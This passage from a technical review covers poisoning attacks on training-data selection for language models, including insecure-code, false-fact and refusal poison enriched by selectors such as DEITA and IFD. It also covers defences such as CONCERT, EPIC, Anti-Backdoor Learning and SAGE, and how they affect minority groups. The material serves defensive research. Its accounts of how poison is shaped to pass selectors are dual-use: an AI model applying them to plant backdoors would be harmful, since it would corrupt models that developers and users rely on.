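Every selector in the table except AlpaGasus failed to resist at least one kind of poison it was tested on, and AlpaGasus has only one result here. IFD selected none of the insecure code, while DEITA selected all 93 insecure records. Results can differ even between selectors of the same type, as DEITA concentrated false facts and AlpaGasus almost eliminated them.

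The definition of IFD may explain its pattern. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" could follow almost any request, so the instruction does little to make it predictable, whereas code usually follows closely from the instruction. Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Scoring a sample of known poison can show in advance which combinations are vulnerable. The measure is the share of the poison that ranks above the cutoff the clean records alone would set. That share was at least 59.6% in the three vulnerable combinations tested and at most 0.8% in the three immune ones. A developer can use this to test a selector against a known threat before training anything, but the test requires labelled poison, so it can't find poison that nobody has recognised.

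The insecure-code attack worked on a 32-billion-parameter model. Over three runs, the models wrote insecure code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 test cases, compared with none for clean models, and ordinary coding ability hardly changed. The researchers later narrowed the set of security flaws they counted but did not retrain the models on the smaller pool, so the enrichment factor of 6.67 and the rate of insecure code come from slightly different data.

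The effect on false facts was smaller, and it came from how much poison the selector let in, not which poisoned records it chose. In one run, IFD selected 825 records, 200 of them poisoned, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell from 36.2% to 30.7%. Replacing those 200 with a random sample from the attacker's 500 records produced the same score. When the researchers trained on the whole pool of 5,500, including all 500 poisoned records, the average drop was 3.4 points and not statistically significant. For this attack, the proportion of poisoned records seems to matter more than their number.

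### What an enrichment factor above 10 means

Ren and colleagues also report an enrichment factor of 10.78 with 1% poison. This exceeds the limit of 6.67 because it comes from a different test, where a 5% budget raised the limit to 20. By the formula, about 54% of the poisoned records were selected, and they made up about 11% of the selection. The researchers did not train a model on this selection, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

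In the same series of tests, lowering the poison rate from 10% to 0.5% raised the enrichment factor from 7.04 to 12.81, because fewer poisoned records were competing with each other for selection. The higher factor doesn't mean the attack was more dangerous, since the poison's share of the selected data fell from about 70% to 6.4%.

The enrichment factor for false facts also rose with the size of the scoring model, from 2.84 to 7.04 at the 5% budget. Poison prepared with an 8-billion-parameter model still reached a factor of 7.07 against a 32-billion-parameter model. Unlike ALA, the attack kept its advantage on transfer, although both language models belong to the same family.

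### Difficulty, quality and influence are different scores

Only IFD scores difficulty directly. The results for the other selectors show that an attacker can aim for high scores on other measures, which is weaker evidence about systems that favour hard examples.

Unlike a difficulty score, a quality score is meant to pick out clear, well-written records. Crude poison usually scores poorly. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that strict quality filters removed openly harmful records but kept more than 90% of those that the researchers had rewritten to score well.

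Influence scores lie somewhere in between. One version, self-influence, measures how strongly training on a record changes the model's loss on that record. High values often point to outliers or wrong labels, so the score overlaps with difficulty. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, picked 100 harmless records using a length-adjusted form of this score. Training on them weakened a model's safety behaviour far more than training on 100 random records did. The records were not poisoned, so selecting unusual data can do harm even when nobody has tampered with it.

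Selecting difficult examples doesn't reliably help minority groups either. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, compared five scores and five ways of selecting data on ten benchmarks. Subsets of difficult examples could contain less of the spurious correlation, but models trained on them did not always do better on the worst group. Models trained on very small subsets of typical examples could reach a high average accuracy that hid poor results on some groups.

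### A defence based on suppliers and a second opinion

CONCERT, the defence that Ren and colleagues propose, has two parts. Neither needs examples of poison or a filter for harmful content.

The first part audits suppliers. If a supplier contributes n of the N records and the developer selects k, chance alone would select about n × k/N of that supplier's records. The audit calculates the probability that chance alone would select as many as the selector did. In the insecure-code test, the attacker contributed 93 of the 1,488 records, and the developer selected 223. Chance would select about 14 of the attacker's records, but DEITA selected all 93. A correction for the number of suppliers keeps false alarms rare. In simulations where selection didn't depend on the supplier, the audit flagged at least one supplier in 2.9% to 5.1% of cases.

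The audit needs reliable records of who supplied which data, and it works badly if the attacker uses several accounts. When the poison was spread over six suppliers, the standard version detected it 28.5% of the time for false facts and 17.3% for insecure code. A more sensitive version reached 48.3% and 33.8%.

An honest supplier can also trigger the audit. Unusually good data will be selected more often than expected by chance, and so will rare, difficult data in a system that favours hard examples. Honest clients with a high loss face the same problem in federated learning. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing flagged suppliers rather than removing them automatically.

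The second part asks another selector for its opinion. The developer ranks all the records with both selectors, with the best record first, and gives each record the worse of its two ranks:

combined rank = the larger of (rank under the first selector, rank under the second)

The system then keeps the k records with the best combined ranks. A record in the top 1% under one selector but only the top 60% under the other counts as a top-60% record, so it will probably be left out. The method pairs the first selector with the one whose ranking correlates least with its own, so poison shaped for one should have no special advantage under the other.

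DEITA was the first selector tested. The last two rows of the table show the share of its high-value clean records that remained.

| | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment, DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| Enrichment, CONCERT | 0.67 | 0 |
| Reduction in harm to the trained model | 75% | 100% |
| Clean records kept, CONCERT | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Clean records kept, second selector alone | 51.4% | 60.1% |

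The developer shouldn't simply switch to the second selector, because that would lose nearly half of the valuable clean data (last row). The false-facts result comes from one training run and the insecure-code result from three. The extra computing time was modest. Scoring a pool of about 5,500 records took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor, instead of four minutes.

CONCERT works only if the second selector ranks the poison low, and these tests made that likely. For insecure code, the only available partner was IFD, which selects none of that poison when used alone. For false facts, CONCERT could choose AlpaGasus or LESS, which were immune, or IFD, which was not. It chose AlpaGasus without any knowledge of the poison, but this was only one choice, and two of the three options were good. Ren and colleagues found that an arbitrary pair of selectors doesn't provide protection.

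CONCERT was not tested with a difficulty-based first selector, the case that matters most for hard examples. A developer could protect IFD against refusal records by pairing it with DEITA, which selected about 14% of them. Pairing it with LESS would be much riskier, because LESS selected about 78%.

An attacker who knows both selectors could look for records that both would select. The researchers tested this by choosing the versions with the best combined rank from a fixed set. For insecure code, still none were selected. For false facts, the enrichment factor under CONCERT rose only from 0.44 to 0.56, though this poison set was weaker and reached only 1.64 under DEITA alone. They did not test an attacker who writes new records with both selectors in mind.

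The agreement rule may also exclude rare legitimate records, because it drops any record that scores high only on difficulty. The share of clean records kept doesn't show whether this happens, since it is measured across the whole pool and not for individual groups.

### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives rewards for good answers. A developer can make training more efficient by choosing hard problems more often, but this might also give extra weight to poisoned problems. A limited search found no tests of whether this happens.

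Researchers have studied other ways to poison reinforcement learning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists attacks that manipulate a system's rewards, actions or environment, but none that exploit how often training returns to a problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each problem, scores them with a fixed rule and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. GRPO uses no human preference labels, so an attacker can't poison it through them. The paper also cites an attack on a decentralised version, in which untrusted computers generate the answers. Neither point covers an attacker who supplies the problems.

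A maths problem with a false answer key would resemble dirty-label poison. The model's correct answers would count as failures, so even an easy problem would look hard. Suppose the developer selects problems in proportion to how often the model fails them, and the model fails ordinary problems 20% of the time and poisoned ones every time. Poison that makes up 1% of the available problems would then make up about 4.8% of the problems selected for training.

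With GRPO, however, the model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, because no answer scores better than the rest. An attacker would therefore need false answers that the model already gives occasionally. If one answer out of eight matched the false key, it would earn a reward of 1 against a group average of 0.125, and training would reinforce it. A developer who dropped every problem that the model never solves would remove poison whose false answers the model never gives, along with any legitimate problems that are still too hard.

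## Do general poisoning defences help, and what do they cost minority groups?

A developer who wants to give hard examples extra weight could first clean the data with a defence built for ordinary training. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues sort such defences by whether they rely on poison being hard to learn, easy to learn, or different from a sample of clean data. That assumption largely determines how a defence affects minority groups. A defence that removes hard or unusual examples also tends to remove minority examples such as blond men and waterbirds on land. A defence that looks for easy examples should spare them, but can miss the small amounts of poison that extra weight amplifies most.

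### EPIC: dropping isolated examples

DORO, which discards the highest losses, assumes that bad data are hard to learn. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, propose a defence called EPIC, which looks at gradients instead of losses. An example's gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. EPIC works as follows:

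1. Train the model normally for a few epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids. These are real examples, picked so that every other example has a gradient close to one of theirs.
3. Assign every example to the nearest medoid in its class.
4. Drop each medoid that attracted no other example.
5. Continue training on the rest, and repeat steps 2 to 4.

Yang and colleagues designed EPIC for clean-label attacks such as gradient matching. A poison that pushes the model strongly towards misclassifying the target has a gradient unlike those of its own class. Its gradient also differs from those of the other poisons, because each poison was made from a different picture. Only a few poisons push the model this strongly. In one attack on a model trained from scratch, 8% of the 500 poisons were enough to succeed. These were not the examples with the highest loss, and dropping high-loss examples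 removed more clean data without removing these poisons.

But a waterbird on land can also be isolated, because the training set contains few others like it. To measure the harm, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran three versions of EPIC on poisoned data. One was unmodified, one never dropped minority examples, and one dropped them as early as possible. The table gives each version's worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs, and the attack's success rate against unmodified EPIC.

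| Dataset and attack | Minority examples protected | Unmodified EPIC | Minority examples dropped early | Attack success, unmodified EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, dirty-label backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5% | 55.8 ± 6.0% | 50.7 ± 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1 ± 3.0% | 55.3 ± 3.2% | 48.1 ± 7.3% | 0.2% |
| Waterbirds, clean-label targeted | 50.2 ± 2.0% | 43.5 ± 7.8% | 44.3 ± 8.3% | 13.3% |
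| CelebA (10% sample), dirty-label backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2% | 40.5 ± 4.5% | 34.8 ± 1.1% | 0.1% |

Unmodified EPIC eventually removed almost all of the poison, but it also removed examples from the smallest group at a similar rate. It removed fewer of the landbirds on water and far fewer examples from the large groups. Average accuracy stayed between 94% and 95%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the harm.

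The largest loss was on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 54.8% when minority examples were protected from EPIC and 40.5% when they were not. Both models used EPIC, so the gap measures the harm from dropping minority examples, not the full effect of the defence. These figures come from a 10% sample of CelebA, which contains only about 150 blond men. The gap fell from 14.3 points to 9.2 with 20% of CelebA, 3.9 with half of it and 2.3 with all of it, perhaps because a blond man in a larger dataset is more likely to have a close neighbour. The last figure is smaller than the variation between runs. With all of CelebA, unmodified EPIC had a worst-group accuracy of 43.6%, within the range of 41% to 47% that ordinary training reached without a defence in the subpopulation tests. Those tests used a different attack, so the comparison is rough, but on the full dataset EPIC may have been little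 worse for blond men than ordinary training.

The low attack success rates are also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not run the attacks on the same training procedure without EPIC. The subpopulation attack failed on CelebA under ordinary training with no defence, so it might have failed on Waterbirds without EPIC too. The backdoor attack is more likely to have worked without EPIC, because a similar trigger worked well under ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but nobody measured how much of the fall to 0.1% was due to EPIC.

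### A weaker result against gradient matching

EPIC did worst against gradient matching, one of the attacks it was meant to stop. Under all three versions of EPIC, the model misclassified two of the 15 targets, the same number as under Just Train Twice when the researchers kept the poison out of the selected set. A clean model may also have misclassified those two photographs.

Han and colleagues tested EPIC against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. When the poisoned images were altered at medium strength, EPIC removed about 20,200 images, or 40% of the training set, but only about 60 of the poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200 poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 95% to 5%. Yang and colleagues would explain this by saying that EPIC caught the few poisons that made the attack work.

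Another result in the same test makes this less certain. The Deep k-NN defence, which removes images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, removed only about 225 images, including 39 poisons, and the attack's success rate fell to 10%. The resulting model was 90% accurate, compared with 95% without a defence. Removing less than half a percent of the images is unlikely to lower accuracy by five points, so the defended and undefended models may have differed in some other way that also weakened the attack.

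### EPIC combined with Just Train Twice

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then tried to get the benefits of both methods on Waterbirds. They ran EPIC on data with the white-square backdoor and removed every image it flagged from the set that Just Train Twice would repeat. The flagged images stayed in the training data at their original weight. They stopped EPIC at three different epochs to vary how many images it flagged.

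None of the three settings both prevented the attack and preserved worst-group accuracy. Stopping EPIC early left too much poison with extra weight, while stopping it late enough to bring the attack's success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. A perfect filter that flagged only the poison would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80% and the attack's success rate below 1%.

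A loss of more than 35 points leaves worst-group accuracy at no more than about 46%, lower than with ordinary training on Waterbirds in either of the earlier comparisons (60.0% and 72.6%). The way Just Train Twice assigns weight can explain this. Suppose EPIC flags all the waterbirds on land and all the poison, but nothing else. Just Train Twice still repeats its other errors a hundred times, and these are mostly images from the large groups and landbirds on water. By the same calculation as for the poison, the waterbirds on land, which the method is supposed to help, then fall from 1.2% of the training data to about 0.2% of the effective training set.

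### Robust averaging in federated learning

Some federated defences assume that malicious updates are outliers. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested three of them with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round:

- The median rule sets each parameter's change to the middle of the values that the clients send.
- Trimmed mean discards the two highest and two lowest values for each parameter and averages the other six.
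- SparseFed changes only 400,000 parameters in each step, fewer than 5% of the total. One version also uses momentum, which carries part of the earlier changes forward.

The table shows how far accuracy fell compared with plain averaging. In the uneven setting, only 10% of the clients had any examples from the under-represented groups.

| Rule | Data across clients | Fall in worst-group accuracy (points) | Fall in average accuracy (points) |
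|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Even | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Even | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed, no momentum | Even | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed, momentum | Even | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed, momentum | Uneven | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

The median rule is the clearest case, because average accuracy did not fall while accuracy on the worst group fell by almost 24 points. If only one client in ten has photographs of blond men and it sends a large change to some parameter, the median of the ten values hardly moves. The same would happen if the client were malicious. SparseFed's results varied too much between runs to rank it against trimmed mean, or to tell whether uneven data made the harm worse.

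These tests report no attack success rates, so they show how the rules harm minority groups but not whether the rules would have stopped an attack. The tests also did not include a rule that, like FUSE, tries to spare honest clients with high losses.

### STRIP: checking inputs after training

STRIP checks each input to the trained model and leaves the training data unchanged. It makes several altered copies of the input and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model consistently assigns high probability to one answer. A strong trigger should keep the prediction the same even when the rest of the image changes, so unusually low entropy suggests that the input contains a trigger.

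Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried STRIP on a model they had trained with Just Train Twice on poisoned Waterbirds data. At every entropy threshold, STRIP either missed images with the trigger or also flagged clean ones. They suggest this is partly because the heavy penalty on large parameters makes the model less confident, which raises the entropy for clean and triggered images alike.

This was a difficult case for STRIP because the backdoor in this setting worked on only about 20% of images, so the trigger did not control the prediction for most of them. A test on the CelebA model, where the backdoor worked 97.7% of the time, would better show whether extra weight on hard examples defeats STRIP in general.

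### Anti-Backdoor Learning: when poison is easy to learn

Anti-Backdoor Learning, the method of Li and colleagues, relies on the opposite assumption, that a model learns poison faster than clean data. It has two stages. The first minimises

sign(loss − 0.5) × loss

for each example. While the loss is above 0.5, this is normal training. Once it falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples therefore stay near 0.5, while the loss on poisoned ones falls so fast that they slip below it. At the end of this stage, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. The second stage minimises

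average loss on the remaining examples − average loss on the isolated examples

so the model learns the remaining data and unlearns the isolated data. The isolated set doesn't need to include all of the poison, because all the poisoned examples link the same trigger to the same class, and unlearning that link on some of them weakens it for the rest. Isolating 1% of the data was enough even when half of the training set was poisoned.

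Li and colleagues assume that the poison rate is much higher than the share of images that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates, for example 10% compared with 1%. On Waterbirds with 1% poison, the method would isolate the 48 easiest images, exactly as many as the attacker added. But the poisoned pictures are among the hardest for a weak model like the first one in Just Train Twice, so the isolated images would probably be ordinary landbirds on land. The formula averages each set separately, so the 48 isolated images have as much total weight as the other 4,747, or about 99 times as much per image. Anti-Backdoor Learning would then unlearn each of these clean pictures with almost the same weight that Just Train Twice uses to learn each image its first model got wrong.

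Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues may generalise too far in concluding that such defences would fail against realistic attackers, who can add only a little poison. On CIFAR-10, a model trained in the ordinary way, with a light penalty on large parameters, learned a simple trigger from 1% poison. A developer could run the isolation stage on a separate, unrestrained model before Just Train Twice. Poison that is hard for the weak model might be easy for the unrestrained model, while minority examples might be fairly hard for both. No one seems to have tried this.

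Defences of this kind should also harm minority groups less, because those groups' examples are rarely the easiest to learn. A newer defence, from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), gives some support for this. It adds a small branch to the network to absorb easy patterns, including triggers. The branch has too little capacity to learn rare classes, so the main network learns them. On CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, an imbalanced set of traffic-sign images, accuracy on each class was close to that of a model trained on clean data, with small losses in some classes. But these results cover only labelled classes, and the model could still do badly on a hidden group, such as blond men, within a class whose overall accuracy looks fine.

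### Comparing the data with a trusted sample

A developer can also look for training data that differ from a small base set of examples they believe are clean. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues name two detectors from 2023 that work this way with 10 to 1,000 clean examples. One, ASSET, flags the training examples most distinct from the base set. The other, confusion training, adds randomly mislabelled clean examples to the training data. These stop the model from fitting clean examples, so the training examples it still fits are probably poisoned.

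Many base-set defences need more trusted data than this. Han and colleagues list several that use 1,000 examples, and one, De-Pois, that by default uses 20% of the training set, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10. The base set also has to be almost perfectly clean. They cite the Meta-Sift researchers' finding that five such defences failed when less than 1% of the base set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one detector worse than random.

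Meta-Sift doesn't require the developer to supply trusted data. It searches the poisoned dataset for a clean subset, of 1,000 examples by default. In tests on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues instead used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, which removed at most about 105 of the 500 poisons. These results give little indication of whether the highest-ranked images are clean. The tests also did not measure whether those images include any members of minority groups, which matters more for those groups.

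Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect base-set defences to flag clean minority examples as poison, because a random base set contains too few of them. A random sample of 100 Waterbirds images has about a 31% chance of containing no waterbirds on land. The researchers propose using a base set that is free of poison and balanced across groups, but they do not test it. They acknowledge that it could be difficult to check the examples for poison and to find enough minority ones.

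### SAGE: learning from known poison

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues published in October 2026, needs far fewer trusted examples because some of them are poisoned. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the developer has 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two confirmed poisons. An image network trained on a different dataset turns every picture into a list of numbers, and SAGE compares these lists to see how similar the pictures are. For each unverified picture, it then calculates

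estimated chance of poison = total weight of the verified poisons / total weight of all verified examples

where a verified example's weight is exp(τ × its similarity to the picture), and τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes the picture if the result is at least 0.5. With 20 clean examples and two poisons, each poison needs on average ten times the weight of a clean example to reach that level.

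Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven clean-label attacks, three targeted and four backdoor. Against Bullseye Polytope, a targeted attack that surrounds the target with poisons in the model's internal representation, SAGE reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 95–100% to zero. Across the three targeted attacks, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and removed no more than 2% of the training set, although a third to a half of the images it removed were clean. It was less effective against the backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from about 90% or more to 13–46%.

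The balance of the verified set mattered more than its size. SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the set had the same number of clean examples from each class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the examples were chosen at random. This comes closest to testing a balanced base set, but the set was balanced across labelled classes, not hidden groups, and Han and colleagues did not measure worst-group accuracy.

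SAGE is also poorly suited to the white-square attack, because it compares pictures without looking at their labels. A landbird falsely labelled "waterbird" closely resembles thousands of correctly labelled landbirds, so SAGE could remove many of those correctly labelled pictures when given verified examples of the poison. Comparing only pictures with the same label might help, but if the background dominates the comparison, SAGE might instead remove waterbirds on land, since they would be the pictures labelled "waterbird" most similar to the poison. Either way, the developer must already have found some of the poison, which is unlikely if no one suspects an attack.

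### Defences tested on both measures

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no other defence with reported results for both attack success and worst-group accuracy. The nearest results concern overall fairness or imbalanced classes. *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* evaluates several defences and finds that many of them increase robustness to poisoning but reduce fairness between sub-populations. It proposes a measure of this harm for standard use in testing any defence.

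Minority classes can also suffer when a defence misses poison. *RPP* (2026), which proposes a detector for imbalanced data, reports that imbalanced datasets were easier to attack than balanced ones at the same poison rate. It adds that defences tend to learn the patterns of the large classes and miss subtle triggers in the small ones. So a defence that removes few minority examples isn't necessarily good for minority classes, since it may be leaving poison in their data.

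### What a developer can check before the final training run

Without a defence that reliably passes both tests, the developer can at least measure how exposed a training procedure is to poisoning, using three checks before the final run. Researchers have only partly tested each check.

| Check | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Plant harmless test poison, then measure attack success and worst-group accuracy | Planted poison as an audit of ordinary and federated training; both measures together in research on Just Train Twice and GEORGE | The full audit on a method that upweights hard examples |
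| Examine what the method selects for extra weight | Share of known poison and of each group in the selected set | Inspecting the set to find unknown poison |
| Compare contributors' shares of the selected set | Supplier audit on text that a selector chose for language models | The same audit on an upweighted set |

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes an audit that uses planted poison. The developer adds a trigger to a few training examples, gives them a chosen label and trains the model. The developer then repeats this with increasing amounts of poison to find the rate at which the model begins to learn the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this rate the resistance point, and estimate it as the rate at which the trigger reaches half its maximum effectiveness. One audit took 27 training runs, with poison rates from 0.001% to 1%. On CIFAR-10, the resistance point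 was 0.006%, or three images.

The test trigger covers 5% of the input, which makes it easier to learn than a realistic one. If a model resists this trigger at some poison rate, it should also resist subtler triggers at that rate. The developer can then compare that rate with the amount of data one contributor could supply, and limit contributions if necessary. Poison already in the data doesn't disturb the measurement, because a model can learn several backdoors at once.

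They also searched for training settings that raise the resistance point. On CIFAR-10, a fivefold increase lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, a roughly ninefold increase by 14.8, and a hundredfold increase by 42.4. When they removed 90% of the cat pictures from the training set, the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. So average accuracy isn't enough for this audit either, and the developer should choose settings by both worst-group accuracy and attack success.

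The audit needs a change before it can work for Just Train Twice. An easily learned trigger is a cautious test for ordinary training, because poison is more dangerous there the faster the model learns it. In Just Train Twice, the first model might learn a large, obvious trigger so well that those pictures no longer count as errors and get no extra weight. The test would then underestimate the danger of a harder trigger. It would be safer to plant several kinds of poison, including a small trigger on falsely labelled pictures from the easiest group, and to run both stages of the method on each.

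The developer can make the second check after the first stage, when the method has chosen the examples to repeat. The share of the planted poison that ends up in this set shows whether the method would give extra weight to a real attacker's examples. The set is also a good place to look for poison the developer didn't plant, because the method has concentrated it there. In the CelebA backdoor experiment, poison made up 1% of the data but about 8.7% of the selected images. A random sample of 50 selected images would therefore have about a 99% chance of containing at least one poisoned image, compared with about 39% for 50 images from the whole dataset. An inspector could spot a white square or a plainly wrong label, but would probably miss a clean-label poison.

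The third check applies CONCERT's supplier audit to the upweighted set, and it requires records of who supplied each example. Just Train Twice selected about 8.2% of the Waterbirds images. A random selection of the same size would include about four of an attacker's 48 pictures, whereas Just Train Twice would select about 47. But if one honest contributor had supplied all 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, a random selection would include about five of them and Just Train Twice about 53. The audit would flag both contributors, and someone would have to look at the pictures to tell which one was the attacker.
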